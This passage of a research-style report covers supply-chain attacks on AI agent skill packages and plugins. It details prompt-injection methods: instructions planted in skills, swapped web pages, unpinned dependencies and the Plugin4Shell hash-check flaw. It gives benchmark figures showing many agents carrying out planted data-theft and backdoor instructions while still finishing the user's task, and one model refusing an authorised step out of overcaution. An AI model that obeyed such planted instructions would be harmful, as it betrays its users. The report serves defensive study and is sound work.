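The two largest studies suggest that well below 1% of packages in big marketplaces are deliberately malicious, though the rate is much higher where attackers are running a campaign. The 26.1% figure is more useful as an estimate of how many packages deserve a closer look.

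None of these rates gives the chance that a particular user will install a malicious package, because an attacker can upload hundreds of packages that hardly anyone downloads. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of packages on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads, while 77.86% of packages had no stars or comments. Popular packages may be safer on average. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used packages on skills.sh in February 2026. But by August, Zenity had found a malicious package among the top 150 of a popular marketplace. It had gone undetected for several months and had more than 250,000 installations.

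### What detectors achieved by late 2026

Scanners' detection rates depend heavily on the test. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that their critical-level checks caught 90% to 100% of the malicious packages they had confirmed. On *MalSkillBench*, Snyk's scanner caught only 28.7%, although 93.2% of its alarms were correct. Scanners usually do better on malware their developers have already studied.

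Scanners designed for ordinary program code also miss malicious instructions. Liu and colleagues tested three such scanners on 100 packages, and none detected any of the prompt injections. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that only 44.3% of 48,682 ClawHub packages contained executable code, so these scanners would have nothing to inspect in the rest.

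Newer detectors read the instructions and code together. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, tested one on 556 cases from a benchmark called SkillTrustBench. It caught 95.9% of the dangerous packages and wrongly flagged 4.22% of the safe ones. Ou and colleagues built a detector that uses small language models, which a company can run on its own computers without sending private code to an outside service. They measure its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

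F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Their detector scored 0.966 out of 1 on SkillTrustBench and 0.905 on *MalSkillBench*, but only 0.807 on a benchmark of malicious packages that researchers had found in real marketplaces. It took 19 to 29 seconds per package, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a marketplace.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because malicious packages are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 30,000 packages and 100 of them are malicious, which is ESET's rate of about 1 in 300. If the SkillTrustBench results held there, Gandhi and colleagues' detector and SkillSieve, a more cautious detector from the same comparison, would perform as follows:

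| Detector | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' detector | 96 | 1,262 | 7% |
| SkillSieve | 55 | 179 | 24% |

A marketplace that automatically blocked everything the first detector flagged would reject about 13 harmless packages for each malicious one. The second would cause fewer false alarms but let through almost half of the malicious packages. Holding flagged packages for human review, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for critical findings, therefore makes more sense. The ratio of 13 to one is only a rough estimate, because the harmless packages in a benchmark may be easier or harder to judge than ordinary ones.

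Using several scanners doesn't remove the need for that review. Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 ClawHub packages that all three checked.

Another approach is to run the package. Zenity's free service AI Total has an agent use each package in an isolated environment with fake passwords and files, and records what happens. This can reveal a download that isn't in the package itself, like the one in Cherny's demonstration. But a test covers only what the package does during that run, so a clean result doesn't prove the package is safe.

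Two harmless packages can also be dangerous together. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a backup package that copies a user's keys into a shared folder and a debugging package that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. An attacker who can get an agent to use one after the other can expose the keys without changing either package. When the researchers checked 1,587 packages from 75 popular GitHub repositories, they found two dangerous combinations. They also confirmed 53 apparently unintentional weaknesses in individual packages.

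### What a sandbox would have stopped

No detector catches everything, so it is worth limiting what an installed package can do. Sandboxing does this by running the package's scripts in an environment that restricts which files they can open and which internet addresses they can contact. Cherny recommends sandboxing skills and treating every package like a program downloaded from the internet.

Suppose a sandbox lets scripts use only the current project folder and a short list of approved addresses. In the three cases above, it would have had these effects:

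| Case | Effect of the file limit | Effect of the network limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cherny's GIF package | Ransomware could encrypt only the project folder | The script could not download the ransomware |
| ClawHavoc, if the agent ran the helper program in the sandbox | Saved passwords and wallets would be out of reach | The program could not send stolen data to the attacker |
| ClawHavoc, if the user ran the helper program directly | None | None |
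| Paperclip copies | Keys elsewhere on the machine would be out of reach, but not those in the project folder | The program could not send stolen keys to the attacker |

The file limit alone would not have been enough to stop the Paperclip copies. On a Mac or Linux machine, the malware searched 127 locations, and 56 of them were in the project folder, where developers often keep keys because their own programs need them. The network limit matters more in this case because it can stop the malware from sending stolen keys to the attacker.

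Sandboxing the agent would not have protected the ClawHavoc users who ran the malware themselves. A company can reduce that risk by stopping employees from installing unapproved programs, but most people using a personal agent have no administrator to do this.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. If a package's instructions lead the agent to forward private email, the agent can do so through its ordinary email skill without running a script, so that skill still needs its own policy check.

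Many legitimate packages need the same access as malware. Ou and colleagues note that a package for deploying software may have to use the network and run commands, while one for processing documents usually doesn't. A backup package needs to read files outside the project, and a security testing package may have to look for exposed passwords. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub packages fetch third-party material such as web pages, so an agent using them can't work if it can reach only a short list of addresses. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't check two of their 55 proposed fixes because sandbox restrictions blocked the necessary installation.

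A single sandbox setting for every package is likely to be too strict for some or too loose for others. A document package could start with no network access, and a deployment package could have access only to the company's own servers, but someone has to choose the settings for each package.

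## Skills and plugins that changed after review

A scan or review covers a package as it is that day, and an agent may later use something different. The Paperclip copies, for example, were harmless when they appeared on skills.sh, and the attacker added the malicious instructions about a week later. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if the check still applied.

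Suppose that on Monday the manager of the online shop approves a package that helps the support agent make return labels. The package has an instruction file and a script. The script uses a free library to draw barcodes, and the instructions send the agent to the courier's website for the current label rules. The manager has read both files, but the agent's behaviour on Thursday also depends on the library and the web page.

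Let *f* be the package's own files, *s* the outside software they load, and *w* the web pages whose instructions the agent follows. With 0 for the time of review and 1 for the time of use, the manager's approval still describes what the agent uses only if

*f*₁ = *f*₀, *s*₁ = *s*₀ and *w*₁ = *w*₀

In 2026 the security companies AIR and SafeDep published an example of each kind of change. AIR changed a web page, SafeDep described a changing library, and AIR later found that four coding agents could install the wrong files.

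### AIR's landing page package, June 2026

On 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published an experiment that they say took less than an hour to prepare. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes the package they wrote, which offered to build a landing page (a one-page website for a brand or product) after a short interview with the user. The package relied on Stitch, a real design tool from Google, and sent the agent to an outside documentation page for setup help. The page's address contained Stitch's name, but AIR owned the page.

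According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers then sought users by proposing the package to a community repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The package was accepted after a few days and then benefited from the stars people had given to the whole repository. AIR also paid for an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to read an instruction file.

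After the package passed its checks, AIR changed the outside page, so agents that used the package received different instructions even though nobody had altered the package itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the new instructions were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

Every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the package safe. They examined only the package, which contained no malicious code. A scanner that also opened the link at that time would probably have found a harmless page.

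Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same setup instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know Google's real address to notice. The fake bridge in the wallet tests was hard to recognise for the same reason. A scanner that looks for hostile wording is therefore unlikely to help much. Checking who owns each linked website might help, though a legitimate website can also change owners.

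### How much of the story outsiders can check

Hoppe, who writes for a company that offers AI consulting, compared AIR's report with the public record on GitHub. The record includes the proposal to add the package, the review and the file, which was still available in September. This confirms that the package got into a community repository.

The figure of 26,000 agents comes from AIR itself. The GitHub record shows that the repository accepted the package but doesn't show how many agents used it, so it can't confirm the figure. The number of people is also uncertain, since one person may run several agents.

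AIR writes in *Plugin4Shell*, a later report on a different flaw, that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". That is a strong description of collecting email addresses. But the agents that sent addresses had followed AIR's instructions, so a criminal could probably have made them do something worse. AIR sells protection for agent add-ons, so it benefits if the danger looks large.

AIR also scanned 142,836 packages and reported that 17,822 of them (12.5%) relied on outside sources for instructions. The behaviour of these packages could change in this way, but they aren't necessarily malicious, and many may only point to the documentation of the tool they use. The figure is therefore more useful for estimating how many packages a ban on outside instructions would affect than for estimating how many are malicious.

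### SafeDep's changing dependency

A package can also change through a dependency, which is other software that it needs to run. In January 2026, SafeDep, which makes tools for checking open-source software, demonstrated this with a constructed example in its *Agent Skills Threat Model*. The example is a package that tidies the layout of code, and its script uses a small library from PyPI without specifying a version.

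When the agent runs the script, a helper program reads the list of dependencies and downloads the latest version of the library. The version available during review is harmless, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong. If the package's author also controls the library, they can publish a malicious version months later, and the package will start using it. SafeDep ran no malicious code, so the example shows how the attack would work but not that anyone has used it.

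In AIR's experiment, the changed part was text, and a model might have noticed something odd about it. Here, the changed part is code that the agent runs without reading, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would still run it.

SafeDep doesn't blame Python or the helper program. The Python format recommends but doesn't require naming the version of each dependency, so a malicious author can leave it out. Liu and colleagues treated a missing version as a low-severity risk in their marketplace survey. That seems reasonable when an attacker would first have to take over someone else's library, but too mild when the package's author owns the library.

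### What a hash can prove

The usual defence against unwanted changes is pinning, which means recording the exact version to install. A version number is a weak record because someone may be able to assign the same number to different files.

A hash, the kind of fingerprint in AP2's mandates, is stronger because a program calculates it from the content. Git, which most of these plugin sources use, gives each saved state of a project a 40-character hash.

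Let *H* be the function that calculates the hash, and let *h* be the hash recorded at review, so that *h* = *H*(*f*₀). An agent can detect a change by calculating the hash of the files it has just installed and continuing only if

*H*(*f*₁) = *h*

The agent has to calculate the hash from the installed files. If it only requests version *h* and assumes it received that version, the recorded hash provides no protection.

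The check also covers only the hashed content. In AIR's experiment and SafeDep's example, the package's own files stayed the same, so the check would have passed.

### Plugin4Shell, September 2026

Coding agents can install plugins, which are bundles that may contain skill packages, scripts and connections to MCP servers. They are different from the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI closed in 2024. A plugin marketplace lists where to download each plugin and can pin a plugin to the hash of the reviewed version. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository.

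On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that the installed files matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could get the agent to install other files, and the agent would still report the approved version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

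The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, but didn't need to deceive a model or break into the marketplace. Digital Matters notes that this control could come from a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of ownership. AIR says it had earlier been able to take over the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. Those counts also come from the company itself.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a user who had installed the plugin would receive the malicious version without doing anything else. In *Plugin4Shell*, a German account of the flaw, Sakis (2026) explains that an attacker could wait until the marketplace had approved a harmless update before switching the files.

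AIR says that a malicious plugin "does not need to escalate anything", because it already runs with the employee's rights. This is true of the plugin, but the person who switched the files can now use those rights through it without having been given them, which is privilege escalation in a broader sense.

An attacker could probably have reached far fewer than the "millions of agents" affected according to AIR's headline, because the attack worked only through a plugin whose repository the attacker controlled. Sakis also cites The Register as reporting no known attack as of 21 September.

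### Fixes, versions and missing advisories

The repair is small. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR found the flaw in May and told all four makers in June, but their responses differed:

| Agent | Fix | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention it. AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June |
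| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The list of changes includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | Digital Matters found no announcement of a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | AIR says Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the program and won't repair it |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four makers and no CVE number, the standard identifier for a published flaw. OpenAI's list of changes independently supports AIR's account. The Claude Code version number comes from AIR's report of what Anthropic told it.

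Sakis criticises Anthropic because someone who read only the release notes would not have known that the June update fixed a security flaw. One reason to say little at the time was that a clear note might have shown attackers where to look before the other makers had fixed the same flaw. That reason became much weaker once AIR published the details in September.

GitHub responded that its hosting service already blocks the method. Sakis accepts that this protects plugins stored on GitHub, but adds that Copilot also allows plugins from other hosts. AIR objects to limiting marketplaces to plugins stored on GitHub, because this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not stop the variant that worked on Gemini CLI. The agent should make the comparison because it installs the files.

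### Which remedy would have stopped which change

Each remedy below covers only some of the things that can change.

| Remedy | AIR's web page | SafeDep's dependency | Plugin4Shell | Cost in delayed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning the package's version | No, the package didn't change | No, the package didn't change | No, the plugins were already pinned | Fixes wait until someone approves a new version |
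| Verifying the hash after installation | No | No | Yes | None beyond the delay from pinning |
| Locking dependencies | No | Yes, if the locked version is harmless | No | Fixes to libraries wait until someone updates the lock |
| Forbidding outside instructions | Yes, if software enforces the ban | No | No | Copied documentation can become outdated |
| Asking again after a change | Only if it covers web pages | Only if it covers dependencies | Only if it checks the installed files | Each update waits for the user |

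Pinning alone would have stopped none of these three, but the hash check needs a pin to compare with. A pin also helps against simpler attacks. Anyone who had pinned a Paperclip copy before 11 July would have kept the harmless version. Red Hat (2026) warns that plug-in updates may have neither a pinned version nor a hash. Reinstalling then fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

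**Locking dependencies** means recording the exact version, and preferably the hash, of every library the package uses, including the libraries that those libraries use. Otherwise, an attacker could make the change in one of these indirect dependencies. A malicious author won't include a lock voluntarily, so the marketplace or the agent has to refuse packages without one. The package's own hash should also cover the lock, or the author could change it later.

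Forbidding outside instructions is harder to do well. A written rule for the agent is not enough, as the PocketOS case showed. Blocking unapproved websites is more reliable, but a package like AIR's would then have to include a copy of the documentation. That copy may soon be out of date if the tool is new and changes often.

A less strict rule would let the agent read outside pages but require approval before it installs software or runs a command that isn't in the reviewed package. Ordinary code would have to enforce this. The rule would limit what a changed page could do to the machine, but the page could still influence the agent's answers or its use of skills it is already allowed to call.

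Verified hashes protect *f*, locked dependencies protect *s*, and an enforced ban on outside instructions protects *w*. A company that wants to rely on its review needs some protection for all three. The original review also has to be good, because a malicious package that was approved by mistake will still pass the hash check.

### The cost of waiting for updates

Automatic updates deliver both fixes and malicious changes quickly. A user who turns them off avoids some attacks but may run software with a known flaw for longer.

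Ninety-three days before AIR published the Plugin4Shell flaw, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that fixed it. Users whose agent updated itself were probably protected by the time attackers could read AIR's explanation. A company that had frozen Claude Code at an earlier version was still exposed, and the release notes gave it no particular reason to update quickly.

Users therefore have reason to treat the agent program and its plugins differently. Automatic updates are usually better for the agent, because the user already has to trust its maker. For plugins from many unknown authors, pinning a version and reviewing it is easier to justify. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends turning off automatic updates wherever the agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. Sakis adds that manual updates in such an agent are still vulnerable,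 but that an attacker can no longer deliver one unless the user acts.

A company could also wait a few days before accepting a new version, in the hope that someone else finds a problem first. In the Paperclip attacker's campaign, a one-week wait would have avoided the two malicious Python packages, which researchers noticed within two hours, but not the malicious skill packages, which stayed up for three weeks.

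Waiting also delays urgent repairs. A company could make an exception for updates marked as security fixes, but an attacker can use that label too. Someone would have to check these updates quickly instead of letting them skip the review.

### Asking the user again

Li and colleagues observed that a user's approval stays with a package even after the package changes, which widens the consent gap. Red Hat makes a similar point about plug-ins, where a skill may call a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, although the user approved only the installation.

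Asking for approval after each change would address part of this problem. But someone with 20 packages that each change twice a month would get 40 more prompts a month, and the experiment with Claude Code users suggests that people refuse fewer dangerous requests as they see more prompts. A prompt that reads only "version 1.4 is available" also gives them little basis for deciding.

A better prompt would show what the new version can do that the old one couldn't, such as contacting another website or loading another library. The program could apply smaller changes without asking. But a program that compares only permissions may treat a change in wording as minor, even one like the Paperclip attacker's, which added a few instructions to a setup guide. A company would be safer if one qualified person read all the changes and approved them for everyone else.

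Web pages are especially difficult because they change for many harmless reasons, such as a new date or layout. If the agent asked the user whenever a page's hash changed, most of the prompts would be pointless. Storing an approved copy of the instructions avoids this, and the reviewer can replace the copy when the tool it describes changes.

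## SKILL-INJECT: testing whether agents obey instructions planted in skills

If a hostile package gets through review, the outcome depends partly on whether the agent obeys its instructions. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SKILL-INJECT* by planting instructions in ordinary skill packages and giving agents everyday tasks that used them. In the 26 February version, agents carried out between 8.6% and 67.6% of the less obvious instructions, depending on the model. Beurer-Kellner works for Snyk, which sells scanners for such packages.

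### The same instruction in two workplaces

Suppose a package for making presentations tells the agent to copy each finished file to a backup server run by another company. For an online shop that has hired that company to store its backups, the agent must make the copy to finish its job. But if an accounting firm with no such agreement installs the same package, copying its presentations would give the backup company confidential figures about the firm's clients.

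The instruction is identical in both places, so judging it requires knowing what each employer has authorised. Schmotz and colleagues call such instructions "contextual". They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a transfer of information by the norms of the setting where it happens.

The benchmark also includes "obvious" instructions, which an agent should refuse in any workplace. Examples are instructions to delete all the user's files or to encrypt them as ransomware does.

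For the contextual instructions, the researchers ran each test under three conditions:

- **No policy.** The agent has only the package and the task, so the right answer is debatable.
- **Legitimising policy.** The agent's standing instructions authorise the action, so the agent should carry it out.
- **Warning policy.** The standing instructions forbid the action, so carrying it out is a clear security failure.

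### Why a package is harder to refuse than a web page

An agent summarising a web page needs facts from it but rarely has a reason to follow instructions in it. An instruction addressed to the agent is therefore suspicious in itself, and defences that mark outside text as data rely on this.

These defences don't suit a SKILL.md file, because the user installed it so that the agent would follow it. An agent that ignored every instruction in the file would get nothing from the skill. The agent has to work out which one of perhaps a hundred instructions doesn't belong. Skills also describe company systems that the model has never encountered, so a step that looks strange may be a genuine requirement.

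Attackers can also hide instructions more easily in a skill package than in an email, because an email's recipient may notice them but few people read a whole package before installing it. Designs such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads outside material, have difficulty with packages because a package is supposed to contribute to the plan.

### How the test worked

The benchmark has 23 packages for work such as editing documents, machine learning, payments and healthcare. Schmotz and colleagues wrote 30 obvious and 41 contextual instructions and combined them with user tasks to make 202 pairs, 76 obvious and 126 contextual. Data theft was the largest category of attack, followed by manipulated output and backdoors (hidden ways to get back into a system).

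Each model ran in its maker's coding agent (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google), and every run took place in an isolated container. A separate language model then reviewed the agent's final answer, working folder and command log, and judged whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the planted instruction.

Using the log is a strength of this method, because an agent might not mention the backup server in its own summary. But a language model still has to interpret the log and can make mistakes.

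Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The success rates for contextual instructions without a policy range from 41% to 79% in the text but from 8.6% to 67.6% in the full table. The percentages in that table also fit 139 pairs, not 126. For example, 2 out of 139 is 1.4%, but no whole number out of 126 rounds to 1.4%. The results are therefore more reliable for broad comparisons than for small differences between models.

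### Results by model

The table shows the share of planted instructions that each model carried out. Under the legitimising policy, a higher figure is better. The last column shows how often the model finished the user's task with no policy. A dash means the paper's table of obvious instructions doesn't list the model.

| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, legitimising policy | Contextual, warning policy | Obvious | User's task finished |
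|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | – | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 64.8% |
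| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | – | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | – | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% | 89.6% |

Two models, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, carried out a larger share of the obvious instructions than of the contextual ones, which is surprising because no agent should follow the obvious ones. Some of the obvious attacks hide harmful code in a script with a harmless name, so they are obvious only to someone who opens it. The two sets also use different packages and tasks.

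The agents usually finished the user's work as well. Gemini 3 Flash completed 93.5% of its tasks and carried out 67.6% of the contextual instructions, so it must have done both in many runs. The user would have received a finished presentation and had little reason to suspect anything. The completion rates exclude cases where the attack made the task impossible, for example by deleting files the agent needed.

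A low attack success rate can also mean that a model did little of anything. Haiku 4.5 carried out the fewest planted instructions, but it also finished the fewest tasks. The much older GPT-4, which the full table omits, was an extreme case because, according to Schmotz and colleagues, many of the packages exceeded its context window, so it missed both the task's instructions and the planted ones. The results for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are more encouraging, because they finished 96.1% of their tasks and still resisted more attacks than most of the other models.

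### What the policies changed

The warning lowered the attack success rate for 10 of the 11 models. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose slightly, and Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the instructions that the policy explicitly forbade.

When the legitimising policy authorised the instructions, seven models carried out more of them, as they should, but four carried out fewer.

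The two policies together show whether a model can tell a permitted action from a forbidden one. Let *L* be the share of instructions it carries out under the legitimising policy and *W* the share under the warning policy. A model that always followed the policy would score

*L* − *W* = 100 percentage points

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the highest score, 29.5 points, but also one of the higher attack success rates. Opus 4.5 scored −5.8, so it carried out authorised instructions less often than forbidden ones. Its low attack success rate therefore reflects general caution more than an understanding of the employer's policy. A model that refused every instruction would score zero, even though no attack on it would succeed.

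The wording of the policies may have contributed to this. Both appeared in a block of text presented as coming from a system administrator, with a demand for compliance, as an attacker's text might be. In one run, Opus 4.5 finished the user's task, refused the authorised step and called the policy malicious. The researchers tried other headings, but this did not reliably help. They also placed the policy in a different location for each maker's agent, which could explain some of the differences between model families.

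Opus 4.5 had some reason to be suspicious because, as with Grok's payment order, a claim of authority can't be verified from the text alone. An employer can avoid the problem by putting the decision in ordinary code. The shop's network settings could allow the agent to contact the backup server, and the accounting firm's could block it, so neither agent would need to interpret a policy. This works when the harm depends on where the data goes, but not when a planted instruction makes the agent's report favour a particular product.

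Schmotz and colleagues similarly recommend treating packages as untrusted by default, giving each only the permissions it needs, and checking whether actions with outside effects fit the context.

### Scripts, descriptions and screening

Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script than when it was plain text in SKILL.md. The success rates were 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with plain text for contextual instructions, and 62.8% and 53.7% for obvious ones. In many cases the model had run the script without reading it first.

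Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker added a sentence to the package's description, which the agent loads at startup. Across three models, this raised the average success rate under the warning policy from 26.1% to 43.7%. Reviewers should therefore read the description as carefully as the instructions.

The researchers also asked models to screen packages before use. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean packages and only 4.4% of those with planted instructions. But when a policy authorised the planted action, it recommended none of the packages. Gemini 3 Pro recommended 63.2% of the authorised packages, but also 17.6% of the packages with planted instructions when there was no such policy.

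### SkillSafetyBench, May 2026

A hostile publisher controls more than a skill's instruction file, so *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also alters the files around it, including helper scripts, configuration, reference documents and the agent's stored memory. It contains 155 attacks on 47 ordinary tasks. A separate program for each attack checks for predefined evidence of harm, such as leaked content in the finished document, so the main score doesn't depend on a language model's rating.

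Attack success rates ranged from 15.5% against Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to 50.3% against Codex with GLM-5.1. The rate was 41.8% against Codex with GPT-5.5 and 48.4% against Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading context, such as false examples or summaries, was the most effective kind of attack and succeeded 58.7% of the time on average. Tampering with the programs that run code succeeded only 19.2% of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more careful about changes to running software than about documents that seem relevant to the task.

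The program running the model also affected the results. Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 50.3% of the time in Codex but only 33.5% in Claude Code. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were nearly equal (33.5% and 34.2%), so neither program was safer with every model.

These attacks disrupted the user's work more visibly. On 60 of the cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Some attacks succeeded in runs where the agent also completed the whole task.

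Jin and colleagues tried two defences on the same 60 cases. Written safety guidance for Codex reduced successful attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Guardrails that checked Claude Code's actions blocked several risky ones without lowering the overall success rate. Checks outside the model help only if their rules cover the harm. For example, a rule against dangerous commands will miss a false figure in a report.

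Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027) reran the benchmark in *TRUSS*, a paper for a software engineering conference. Attacks succeeded 38.71% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 46.45% against GPT-5.4, each within about three points of the earlier result. Their system runs a package in a controlled environment, traces any harmful action to the text responsible and rewrites that text. After these repairs, the success rates fell to 19.35% for GPT-5.5 and 29.68% for GPT-5.4.

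### Resistance in newer models

The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in both benchmarks are now history. Their makers have replaced them, and the newer models are better at resisting injections in general:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.
- Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is "much better at ignoring hidden commands" than its predecessor, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.
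- OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

For Google, the two benchmarks stop at Gemini 3, so they can't show whether Gemini 4 has improved.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, quotes figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic has also replaced. In those figures, adaptive attacks during coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8.

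These results may not carry over to skill packages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 became more resistant to hostile text in web pages and tools, but less resistant to hostile text that users paste in. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, also lists pasted text among the topics that need attention with this model. Pasted text resembles a skill package in that the agent receives both from someone it is supposed to obey.

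In an earlier contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks by hiding instructions in outside data. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). In SKILL-INJECT, the same two models carried out 26.6% and 36.7% of the contextual instructions in skill packages.

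That gap fits the argument that packages are harder to refuse, but the tests differ in other ways too:

| Test | Where the hostile text was | What counted as success | Range of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues, contextual, no policy | Skill packages | The agent carried out the instruction, according to a language model | 8.6% to 67.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | Skill packages and the files around them | A program found evidence of the harm | 15.5% to 50.3% |
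| Gray Swan | Outside data that the agent read | The agent did the harm and concealed it from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The contest required concealment, which made success harder. Its success rate also includes every failed experiment by the participants, while the benchmarks use attacks that researchers had already carefully designed. A fair comparison would give the same current model the same instruction in a web page and in a skill package.

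In general, attackers who adapt to a system succeed more often than a fixed set of test cases suggests.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

By the formula used for the Grok wallet, an attack that works 1% of the time has this chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and this can move the figure either way.

The chance of at least one success in repeated attempts is lower if the same agents keep resisting. Suppose half of all agents never obey the planted text, while the other half obey 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent have only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. If one agent in 100 always obeys and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1% however many attempts are made.

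The figure rises if the attacker learns from failures. Suppose the attacker has 100 versions of a text, only one of which works, and tries each once. The average success rate is again 1%, but the attacker is certain to succeed once. An average rate of 1% over 100 attempts is therefore compatible with a chance of at least one success anywhere from 1% to 100%.

Schmotz and colleagues tested repetition by placing each obvious instruction at five different positions in the package and counting it as successful if it worked at least once:

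| Model | One attempt | Five attempts, if independent | Five positions, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 58% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 96% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 99% | 72.2% |

The measured rates are well below what they would be if the attempts were independent of each other, probably because a model refused some instructions wherever they appeared and obeyed others almost every time. The one-attempt figures come from a somewhat different set of instructions and a different judge, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 19.4% and 58%.

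The researchers moved the text around according to a fixed plan, whereas participants in Gray Swan's contest could invent new attacks. The models in the contest failed at a roughly constant rate for all three weeks, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

An attacker who publishes a skill package may not need repeated attempts on one victim. If 10,000 people use the package and the attack works on 1% of them, the expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. The attacker can also install the same agent, test different versions of the attack in private and publish only one that works. The success rate among users may then be far above 1%, and the marketplace's operators never see the failed attempts that could have warned them.

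## CaMeL: a design that stops untrusted text from choosing actions

Even a model that resists most planted instructions will follow some of them. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that any model reading untrusted text may follow instructions in it, and gives that model no way to choose actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, which builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison.

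### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call skills. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call anything. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

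1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model reads neither the email nor the summary, so instructions in the email can't reach the model that has skills. Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model pass on a choice from a fixed list of categories, once ordinary code has confirmed that the choice is on the list. The critic who wanted Supabase tickets and queries in separate contexts proposed a similar design.

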